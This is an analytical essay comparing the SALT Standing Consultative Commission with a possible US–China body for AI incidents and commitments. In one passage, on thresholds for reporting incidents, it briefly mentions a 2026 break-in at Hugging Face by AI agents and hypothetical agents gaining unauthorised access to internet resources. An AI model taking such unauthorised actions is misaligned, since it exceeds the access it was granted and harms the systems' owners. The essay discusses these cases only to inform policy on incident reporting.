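# The SALT Standing Consultative Commission as a Model for a US–China Body on AI

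## What the commission was and which agreements it served

The Standing Consultative Commission was a permanent body in which the United States and the Soviet Union handled the practical side of their first agreements on nuclear arms. The two governments provided for it in May 1972, set it up that December, and sent delegations to it in Geneva at least twice a year. The delegations worked out procedures for carrying out the agreements, such as the steps and dates for dismantling surplus weapons, and took up each side's questions about whether the other was complying. A US–China body charged with carrying out commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) would have much the same two jobs.

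Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commissioners met in private and followed instructions from their capitals, so the commission was closer to a standing negotiation than to a court. Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, told a closed hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance questions took up only a small fraction of the discussion and procedures took up nearly all the rest (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979).

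The commission served three agreements from the start. Two of them, the ABM Treaty on missile defences and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, came out of the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and are together known as SALT I. The third was a short agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, in which the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events. SALT II would have been the fourth.

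### Defences and missiles in one bargain

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system of that period consisted of radars to track incoming missiles, interceptor missiles to destroy them, and launchers for the interceptors. The two governments limited these systems to preserve deterrence. Each held back from a nuclear attack because it expected the other to survive and strike back. If one built a defence that could stop this retaliation, the other would have a motive to build enough missiles to overwhelm it, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) describes an arms race as the likely result. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, also states that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms.

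In 1966 and 1967 the United States suggested that both countries forgo missile defences. The Soviet government replied that the talks should also cover offensive weapons, and the United States accepted. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the two sides reversed positions once the talks were under way. The Soviet side then wanted an agreement on defences alone, while the American side insisted that they at least begin limiting offensive arms. In May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise that combined a treaty on defences with a partial limit on offensive weapons.

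Neither government had initially intended quite this outcome. In early 1969 President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were asking Congress for a limited missile defence called Safeguard. According to the National Security Archive, they wanted it to defend against accidental or small launches, and in particular to protect missile fields in the upper Great Plains. The treaty Nixon signed three years later restricted such systems much more sharply.

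The ABM Treaty had unlimited duration, while the Interim Agreement ran for five years. The American delegation therefore warned on the record on 9 May 1972 that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years. The State Department (1972) repeated this warning in its letter sending the agreements to Nixon.

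### What each agreement restricted

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold at most 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains that this distance was meant to prevent them from forming an effective regional defence. With defences this limited, each side's retaliatory missiles would still get through.

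Further articles restricted indirect ways of building a wider defence. The parties could not develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. They could not give ordinary air-defence missiles and radars the ability to counter long-range ballistic missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode". Any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

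The treaty had immediate effects. According to the U.S. Army, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird stopped construction of the missile-defence site near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and kept only the one in North Dakota, then about 80 per cent complete. The two countries now had to agree on how to dismantle the Montana works, and the treaty gave that task to the commission. A protocol of July 1974 reduced each country to one missile-defence area. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow and the United States kept North Dakota, though the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* notes that the American system has been inactive since 1976.

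The Interim Agreement was simpler in idea. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it "essentially a holding action", a freeze at roughly existing numbers while negotiators looked for something more complete. Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for land-based ICBMs. Either could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers. The State Department's letter has the figures:

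| Item | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers at the freeze | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before replacement rules applied | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The first row is approximate because the agreement contains no figure for land-based launchers, and the Soviet figure is an American estimate. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. Both sides could modernise, but they could not convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, or increase the dimensions of a silo (the underground shaft that holds an ICBM) by more than 10 to 15 per cent. When the agreement's five-year term ended in 1977, SALT II was still unfinished, and each government announced separately that it would keep observing the limits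 if the other did.

SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, replaced the freeze with equal totals. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* limits each side to a combined total of 2,400 land-based and submarine launchers, heavy bombers and long-range missiles carried by aircraft, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, the treaty set lower ceilings for launchers of missiles with several independently aimed warheads, including 820 for land-based ones. Each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM. The treaty relied on an agreed database of weapons instead of one side's estimates, and the commission was to keep it up to date. The commission began drafting procedures for SALT II in the spring of 1979, before the signing, but the United States never ratified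 the treaty.

### Counting from orbit

SALT I gave neither side a right to send inspectors to the other's territory. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which covers verification, provides for no inspections, although the Army's account mentions them. Each government had to rely on its own equipment for watching from a distance, which the treaty calls "national technical means of verification." The Nuclear Threat Initiative's glossary lists satellites, aircraft, and electronic and seismic monitoring devices as examples, and satellites mattered most for SALT I.

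Satellites are easy to blind and even easier to fool, so the two governments made two promises, worded identically in both agreements. The first was not to interfere with the other side's technical means as long as they operated in keeping with international law. The State Department said, for example, that the treaty would prohibit interfering with a satellite in orbit. The second was not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. This covered only new concealment, because neither side had to change its current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could presumably continue to do so.

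Reliance on satellites also determined what the negotiators could usefully limit. Sidney Graybeal, the first US commissioner, had worked on foreign missiles at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for fourteen years before he moved to arms control. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American planning shifted around 1966 from limits on missiles to limits on launchers, because national technical means could monitor launchers more readily. A silo is large, fixed and slow to dig, while a missile can be kept in a shed. In 1964 the United States had proposed freezing the missiles and bombers themselves, but the Soviet government refused, saying this required extensive inspections on Soviet soil. Graybeal suspected that Moscow also did not want to freeze its own inferiority. Still, he regarded Soviet secrecy as an asset that Moscow would always want something in return for giving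 up, and he believed better American monitoring had made SALT I possible.

Under a limit that counts launchers, a country might comply but stockpile spare missiles and reload. SALT II partly addressed this. The parties agreed not to store more ICBMs at launch sites than they normally needed and not to develop systems for rapid reloading. Those rules are harder to check from above than the number of silos, and Graybeal told the senators that one of the key questions about SALT II was whether it overextended American monitoring capabilities.

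Graybeal's testimony separates monitoring from verification, a distinction that people outside the field often miss. In his usage, monitoring is what intelligence agencies do when they report what the other side is doing and how well they can see it. Verification is a judgement policymakers make from those reports. If analysts find a new shaft the size of a missile silo, they can report its dimensions, its location and their confidence in the measurement. Whether the shaft breaks an agreement also depends on the agreement's wording, and Graybeal left that judgement to policymakers, along with what to do about it, when, and in what forum.

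Nobody can therefore judge from satellite data alone whether verification is "adequate". Graybeal thought the answer depended partly on one's view of deterrence. Someone who believes that a small surviving force is enough to deter an attack can tolerate some uncertainty in the monitoring, while someone who worries about the strategic balance will want every provision checked. He also warned that the agencies must avoid a reputation as friends or enemies of SALT, since nobody would then trust their monitoring judgements. In practice the two roles overlap, because analysts choose what to look for and know what the treaty forbids, but dividing the labour keeps a factual report from becoming an accusation before anyone has decided to accuse the other side.

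### How the two sides came to want a permanent body

Satellites can show unusual activity without revealing its purpose, so the two governments needed a place to ask each other about it. The State Department's 1972 letter described a commission where one party might raise a question based on what its technical means had gathered, and the other could supply information to clear it up.

The idea of the commission dates from the first session of SALT, which opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) and a later version of the same short history, which the Carter administration gave the Senate in 1979, both use the phrase "it was suggested" without naming who suggested it. They add that both sides agreed a permanent joint body would probably be useful. A State Department report of July 1979 states that the United States proposed the body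 and the Soviet Union agreed. All three papers are American, so there is only one side's word that the idea was Washington's, but they agree that the Soviet delegation raised no lasting objection. The 1976 version of the history describes the body as dealing with problems that "would inevitably arise", which became "might possibly arise" in the 1979 version, when SALT II was before the Senate. The earlier wording seems more honest, since the agreement was complicated and the two governments distrusted each other.

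Both sides soon included a draft article on a commission in their treaty proposals, and the CIA paper records early agreement on the text that became Article XIII of the ABM Treaty. The Interim Agreement simply referred to that article. The two sides left the details for the next round of talks, in Geneva in late 1972, where a joint working group wrote the founding memorandum. A record of one of the group's meetings, the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), shows that by 18 December they had agreed on the memorandum but were still arguing over the rules of procedure. They signed the memorandum three days later and finished the rules the following May.

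### The commission's life in dates

- 26 May 1972: Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty in Moscow, with an article that calls for a commission.
- 21 December 1972: the two governments establish the commission by a memorandum of understanding.
- 30 May 1973: the commission opens its first session and adopts its regulations.
- Early 1975: the commission holds a special session at American request and takes up compliance questions for the first time.
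- 1980s: disputes over compliance harden, and the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313* shows Washington seeking the dismantling of Soviet radars at Krasnoyarsk and Gomel.
- 13 June 2002: the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty takes effect, and the commission ends with the treaty.

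## Deciding what a US–China body would implement

The commission had written agreements to apply from its first session. A US–China body on AI would start with much less. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had a shared statement about nuclear weapons, an agreement to hold talks on AI, and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also described an understanding about military decisions, but neither government had published its wording. The body's designers would have to find something in this record to implement, or persuade the two governments to write something new.

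### Talks from 2023 to mid-2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but they issued no joint statement and the talks went no further. The White House said its delegation raised misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. American officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not open to negotiation. The talks probably stalled because this ruled out bargaining over China's main complaint.

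Biden and Xi did agree on one rule that November, to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons in human hands, according to the Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). They attached no procedures to it.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers subjects from rare earths to poultry but does not mention AI. It announces two new standing bodies, a Board of Trade that would let the two governments manage trade in non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment that would let them discuss investment. Trump and Xi were evidently willing to create permanent joint institutions, but they did not create one for AI.

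### The September agreement in two versions

AI entered the 2026 talks through the trade negotiators. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting about trade and mentions in its last line that the teams also discussed AI. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) reports eight points of consensus from the visit, including the AI incident channel.

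Each government published its own version of the outcome. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), provides for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), provides for a dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for "AI-related incidents".

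The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. According to the White House, both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* said that China respected the American side's wording, but did not adopt it. The difference hardly matters while the two sides are only talking, but it could matter in a binding text. Many people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so a government could then argue that a rule on superintelligence did not cover the models its companies sell today.

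Neither version sets rules for building or using AI. The two governments pledged to exchange views and set up a channel, but Berkowitz notes that they left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

On the public record, the dialogue has met at most once, as one item in a round of trade talks in September. Both versions refer to the "next" meeting, which suggests that the two governments count the September talks as the first. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says so outright and names He and Bessent as the chairs. It also says that the two teams were preparing the second round within their trade consultations and had set it for 27 November, a date no other outlet seems to have given. On 24 November, a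 photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said only that the next round was due that month, and news coverage up to 30 November does not appear to record that it took place.

The channel was no further along. In mid-November VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the notification mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Two months is not long, though, given that the United States and the Soviet Union took almost seven months after signing the ABM Treaty to found the commission, and five more to adopt its regulations. The lack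 of a definition of an incident is a more serious problem than the delay.

### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also warned against having illusions about the differences between the two countries.

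Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described its scope in more than one way, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without a human.

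These are different rules. Suppose a warship has an AI system that identifies and shoots down incoming drones without a sailor approving each shot. Bessent's first wording would seem to forbid it. His last wording probably would not, because shooting down a drone is not launching a major operation. The word "involved" is also unclear. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

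A human can also be involved without deciding very much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and should work these out in advance.

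The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a proposal, and it does not mention armed forces. Centrum.cz likewise found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's readout. The phrase about human control can't be read as indirect confirmation of Bessent's story, because Xi had already used it in September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he said at the White House that AI development should always be under human control.

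Xi may well have accepted the point in private, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. SALT negotiators used the term "unilateral statement" for a declaration by one party that the other had not accepted, and for now Bessent's account is closer to that than to an agreement. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the point in writing. They are also expected to take up the tariff truce and a set of import duty cuts there, according to AsiaOne.

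### Four functions and the texts they need

Officials and commentators use words like "dialogue", "channel" and "mechanism" loosely, and it helps to separate four things a joint body might do.

- **Warning of incidents.** One government tells the other quickly that something has gone wrong. Both need staff who can receive the message and some shared idea of what is worth reporting.
- **Exchanging views.** Officials explain how they see a risk and what they are doing about it at home. They need only a meeting and an agenda.
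- **Working out procedures.** The two sides turn a general obligation into steps, dates and formats. They need an obligation to start from.
- **Considering compliance.** One government asks whether something the other has done is consistent with an agreement. It needs a text that both accept and some evidence of the conduct.

The September agreement covers the first two. The commission existed for the other two, and it spent most of its time on procedures. The United States and the Soviet Union had a direct communications link for the urgent warnings required by the 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war, and the commission dealt with how they carried out the agreement. An incident channel and an implementation body could divide the work in the same way, so having the channel is no reason to do without the body.

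A compliance question is the most demanding of these, so it makes a good test of what the two governments have. The SALT limit on enlarging missile silos passes easily, since both governments had accepted it and each could photograph the other's silos from orbit. The AI commitments do worse:

| Commitment | Form | Could one side raise a compliance question? |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (November 2023) | Agreement between leaders | Only about whether the talks take place |
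| Human control of nuclear weapons use (November 2024) | Agreement between leaders | Yes in principle, but it has no procedure and evidence would be very hard to get |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Separate but matching statements | Only about whether the two sides meet |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Separate but matching statements | Only about whether it exists, until they define an incident |
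| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's spoken account | Not until both accept a text |
| AI under human control (November 2026) | Xi's remarks in the Chinese readout | No, since it states only a general aim |

The nuclear statement comes closest to a SALT-style obligation, but it would be a poor starting point. To show that humans make decisions to use nuclear weapons, a government would have to reveal part of its nuclear command system, which is among the last things it would let a rival examine.

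The incident channel looks more promising. If an American model caused damage in China today and Washington gave no warning, Beijing could complain, but Washington could reply that it had never agreed to report such events. A short agreement listing which events must be reported, and how soon, would remove that defence. It would also give the new body the commission's two old functions, working out procedures and handling compliance disputes, because the two sides would need a format for the warnings and would sooner or later disagree about whether one had been due.

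Writing the list would be difficult. Specialists who spoke to VOA after the September summit suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally starting a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Triolo's trigger would cover the 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI's models, but Chan's might not. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government is much more likely to report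 the accidents, since it will seldom announce its own attacks.

Triolo also pointed out that before either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident, it needs a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report such incidents. This difficulty hardly arose under SALT, because the two superpowers owned their missiles and knew where they were. With AI, the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) learn of incidents before their governments do, so a government's promise to report incidents is only as reliable as its domestic reporting rules. The international text would probably have to require those rules.

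Gilad Abiri would go further. In Caixin, he proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices touches on the same subject, but only as an exchange of views. If the two governments agreed on a minimum set of tests, either could ask the other whether a named developer had run them before a named release. Some of the evidence would be easy to get, because the release of a commercial model is usually public. But the two governments would have to coordinate how they regulate their leading companies, which is a much more demanding commitment than a duty to warn.

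### Proposals for a standing body

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contains a fairly detailed proposal for a standing body. The two countries would use it to develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information on risks and domestic governance, establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident.

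Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. The two governments would build the body in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The main precedent is the US–China talks on safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from past US–China dialogues that they last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part.

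This design fits the September agreement well because it supplies the definitions and notification procedures that the incident channel lacks. It includes three of the four functions, and post-incident review is the closest it comes to the fourth. Unlike a compliance question, which concerns whether a party met an obligation, a review examines what happened in an incident. It can therefore begin before the two sides have agreed any rules, and is less likely to sound like an accusation. But a government that would rather not explain an incident has no obligation to do so. The design is also hard to reconcile with its own advice to keep the scope narrow, since it covers civilian and military cybersecurity, industry, and each country's domestic governance.

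Similar ideas have some Chinese support. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (李豔) suggests that the two countries set up a mechanism for risk warnings and safety incident reports and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. Li directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the state-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Li presents the September agreement as a continuation of the channel opened at San Francisco, and hopes joint work will gradually expand from research exchanges to technical standards. Red lines would be rules of conduct, so they could raise compliance questions, but Li does not say where they should be drawn or who would decide whether someone had crossed one.

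### Whether to build a body before there is a treaty

The usual argument for starting now is that people cannot build a working relationship during an emergency. Godek and Elmgren want channels in place before a crisis requires them, and Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking first. Bessent has similarly said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Specialists have modest expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks, and Sisson thought that even a small agreement could lay the groundwork for later ones.

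The Boards of Trade and Investment offer some support for this. The White House and Beijing chartered them in May, and according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the Board of Trade began operating in the week of the September summit. The two governments opened it before settling its terms, and in late November they had still not completed the tariff cuts it was to handle. Even so, the board had a definite subject from early on, tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Nobody has yet proposed an equally definite subject for AI that both governments accept.

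The commission's history is a reason not to create a body before there is an agreement for it to implement. American and Soviet negotiators drafted the article establishing the commission alongside the limits it would serve, and the two governments founded it only after signing them, so there is no example of it working without an agreement. The nearest US–China case is the 2024 Geneva talks, which lapsed after one session. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate at present. In his view, the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder to discuss. He does not oppose the dialogue, and thinks it could help both governments understand the risks and build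 some confidence.

Each side also suspects that the other wants limits for its own advantage. Li writes that no country is willing to pause alone, for fear of losing the initiative in computing, military AI or industrial standards. Li also objects to countries using core technologies as bargaining chips or stretching national security to cut off AI supply chains. American actions in the week of the Shenzhen summit could only strengthen Chinese suspicion. Four days before Trump and Xi met, the State Department announced an accord with nine partners to protect AI supply chains and stop technology theft. The next day, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether AI safety limits would serve the same policy. Trump, for his part, told journalists in September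 that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, Al Bayan reports.

Trump is also reluctant to accept rules from anyone. VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, although he added that it has "some bad elements" and needs watching. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same. Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But while Trump is president, an agreement restricting what American companies may build seems very unlikely, and a body designed to implement one would probably have nothing to do.

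These objections are weaker against a duty to report incidents. Reporting an accident does not slow down the country that reports it, so neither government would give up a lead or a chance to catch up. Bessent wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, and Li wants an incident reporting mechanism. Some reluctance would remain, because a warning could reveal how a company's most advanced system works or fails. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information. But a short agreement on which incidents to report, and how soon, is the most plausible first text for a US–China body to implement. If the two governments cannot agree on this, they have little reason to set up a commission.

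## Writing the mandate and the rules of procedure

Even if the United States and China agreed on a list of AI incidents to report, they would have to decide what a joint body could do about the list and how it would meet. The commission's founding texts are a short model. They consist of one article of the ABM Treaty, a memorandum of six articles and regulations of nine paragraphs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed all of them with its 1979 hearing.

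### The seven functions of Article XIII

Article XIII lists seven functions, five of which begin with "consider", so the commissioners could discuss those matters and report to their capitals but not decide them.

Function (a), on compliance, let the commissioners consider whether a party was meeting its obligations, along with "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a government ask about something odd without alleging a breach, and Graybeal told the senators that both phrases had led to exchanges. As Everard notes in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, the commission could not judge which party was at fault or devise a way to correct that party's behaviour.

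Under (b), each side could provide, "on a voluntary basis", whatever information it thought necessary to assure confidence in compliance, so neither could demand documents or send inspectors. The dismantling procedures of 1974, reproduced in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), later required each side to report the number and type of launchers it was dismantling, but still let it volunteer more information if it thought this would help.

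Function (c) concerned unintended interference with national technical means, such as a powerful radar disrupting a satellite. Deliberate interference would break the treaty and so fall under (a). A separate heading for accidents allowed a government to complain without accusing the other of bad intent.

Function (d) covered changes in the strategic situation that had a bearing on the treaty. This was broad enough to include a new weapon or a third country's missiles, but neither government had to act on what it heard.

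Function (e), agreeing on procedures and dates for dismantling missile defences, was the only one that required a joint decision. The treaty had already settled which systems had to be dismantled, so the commissioners decided only how and when.

Under (f), the commissioners could consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments, although these had to follow the treaty's rules. The commission had more freedom over details, since it could amend its regulations and the 1974 procedures as it saw fit.

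Under (g) they could consider further limits on strategic arms, which was also the business of the SALT talks. Graybeal wanted to keep the talks and the commission separate, and he warned negotiators against leaving hard problems for the commission to work out. But he thought the commission could take over amendments, or urgent matters between the two countries, if the next round of talks stalled.

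The list gave the commission no power to rule, vote, inspect or punish. A vote would have served little purpose anyway with one commissioner on each side. Everard quotes a description of the commissioners as able to act as "plaintiff, defendant, or negotiator", depending on their instructions. There was no judge, and each government kept the right to reach its own verdict about the other and to decide whether its supreme interests required it to leave the treaty.

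The two governments left much of this mandate unused. Gloria Duffy, whom Everard quotes, found that they used the commission almost solely for technical compliance issues and practical measures. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT I, had hoped Washington could use it to convey its worries to Moscow more precisely than it had through speeches and budgets. In Everard's view, the two sides arguably never used the commission this way, partly because the Soviet side preferred to keep to technical details. A broad mandate evidently does not produce broad discussion by itself. It had few drawbacks for them, though, and Buchheim valued having a permanent place for such exchanges in a treaty of unlimited duration.

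### What SALT II would have added

Article XVII of SALT II repeated five of the seven functions unchanged and extended the other two. Function (c), which covered unintended interference with verification, now also covered unintended impeding of it. Interference affects the satellite itself, while impeding hides what the satellite is looking at. For example, a shelter that keeps snow off a missile silo might unintentionally hide the silo.

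The new version of (e) covered the conversion and replacement of offensive weapons as well as their destruction. It also required each side to notify the other of completed and ongoing work at least twice a year. The commission's procedures had required similar notifications since 1974, but SALT II put the duty in the treaty itself.

The two sides would have updated their shared database of weapons at each regular session by reporting changes in ten categories, from land-based launchers to heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. If one side's satellites then showed a different number, the commissioners could have asked about that specific discrepancy.

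SALT II also assigned the commission about a dozen specific tasks across its other articles. One was to agree on criteria for deciding which future aircraft counted as heavy bombers. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the US government was having difficulty with such criteria internally and had not yet tried to negotiate them with the Soviets. Delegating a definition to a joint body is risky if neither government knows which definition it wants.

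### Meetings, members and instructions

The American side first imagined a small group of four or five people from each country, led by civilians and meeting three or four times a year. The memorandum of December 1972 instead let each government decide the size of its staff and required only two sessions a year, on dates the commissioners agreed on. They also had to hold a session "as soon as possible, following reasonable notice" if either commissioner asked for one.

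The right to call a session was probably the most useful provision in the memorandum. Without it, a government that disliked a question could have put off the meeting. The United States used it in early 1975 to raise its first compliance questions, and Graybeal recalled that the Soviets agreed without serious problems. The session that opened that January lasted just over two weeks, according to the CIA's list, while the regular sessions up to 1976 lasted roughly five to eleven weeks.

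The regulations of May 1973 set the commission's working procedures. The commissioners took turns presiding. When possible, they were to tell each other in advance what they wanted to discuss, but either could raise any matter within the commission's competence at a meeting without notice. They could exchange written or oral messages between sessions, set up working groups and invite experts. If necessary, they could record the results of a discussion, with English and Russian texts of equal authority. Each side paid its own expenses. The two governments had not amended the regulations by 1979.

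Even small matters of routine could arouse suspicion. The two missions in Geneva normally took turns hosting, and the guest spoke first. Everard relates that the usual American room was once unavailable, so Graybeal asked the Soviets to host twice running. They suspected that he wanted to raise something before they could speak. Writing down a fixed order of hosting and speaking leaves the two sides with less to be suspicious about.

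Each side could choose its own mix of people. In the 1970s the American commissioners were civilians with military deputies. The first Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, was a general, and his deputy, Victor Karpov, was a civilian. Everard, citing Duffy, reports that the Soviet foreign ministry appointed the deputies but the commissioners and their military staff dominated. The American advisers came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence agencies. A senior intelligence officer advised the delegation on what it could say without exposing sources.

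Neither commissioner had much independence. The Americans used an interagency process to choose questions and worked from instructions that the president had approved. According to Everard, the Soviet delegates arrived with their positions already written and could not discuss anything outside their directives.

The minutes of June 1974 show how this worked. At 10.30 one evening Karpov telephoned Graybeal to say that word had come from Moscow. Half an hour later Ustinov handed over Moscow's wording on where each side could dismantle submarines. Graybeal accepted it after adding two words, and Ustinov said that he also had instructions to initial the finished documents. They met again in the small hours and initialled them. Graybeal could evidently adjust a phrase on the spot, but the documents could not be completed until Moscow approved them.

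### The privacy rule

Paragraph 8 of the regulations requires that the commission's proceedings "be conducted in private" and bars it from making them public without "the express consent of both Commissioners". In practice, the press learned when sessions opened and closed, and when and where each meeting took place. According to the CIA minutes, Graybeal and Ustinov left the new procedures out of their press releases after the late-night meetings of June 1974. Graybeal also planned to tell reporters how long the meetings lasted but not the time of day, in case the odd hours started speculation.

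Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the rule had made possible exchanges that were, by international standards, "rather candid and direct", and that he thought it had contributed substantially to the commission's success. He acknowledged that it also conflicted with the American preference for openness, and that he had no complete answer for anyone troubled by this. He pointed out that governments usually negotiate in private and that Congress heard about the results.

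Another reason, he said, was that the Soviets would tolerate almost any form of address in a confidential setting, but not "out in the street". The word "cheating" did come up in the commission. Graybeal added that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation. Alexei Arbatov, whom Everard quotes on the Soviet view, argued that misunderstandings are unavoidable in treaties this complicated and that publicity turns technical details into political conflicts.

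These are all views of people close to the process, and the secrecy makes them hard to check. There was also no public version of the commission to compare it with. Both sides wanted privacy, which is some evidence in its favor, but they could also have wanted it to avoid embarrassment.

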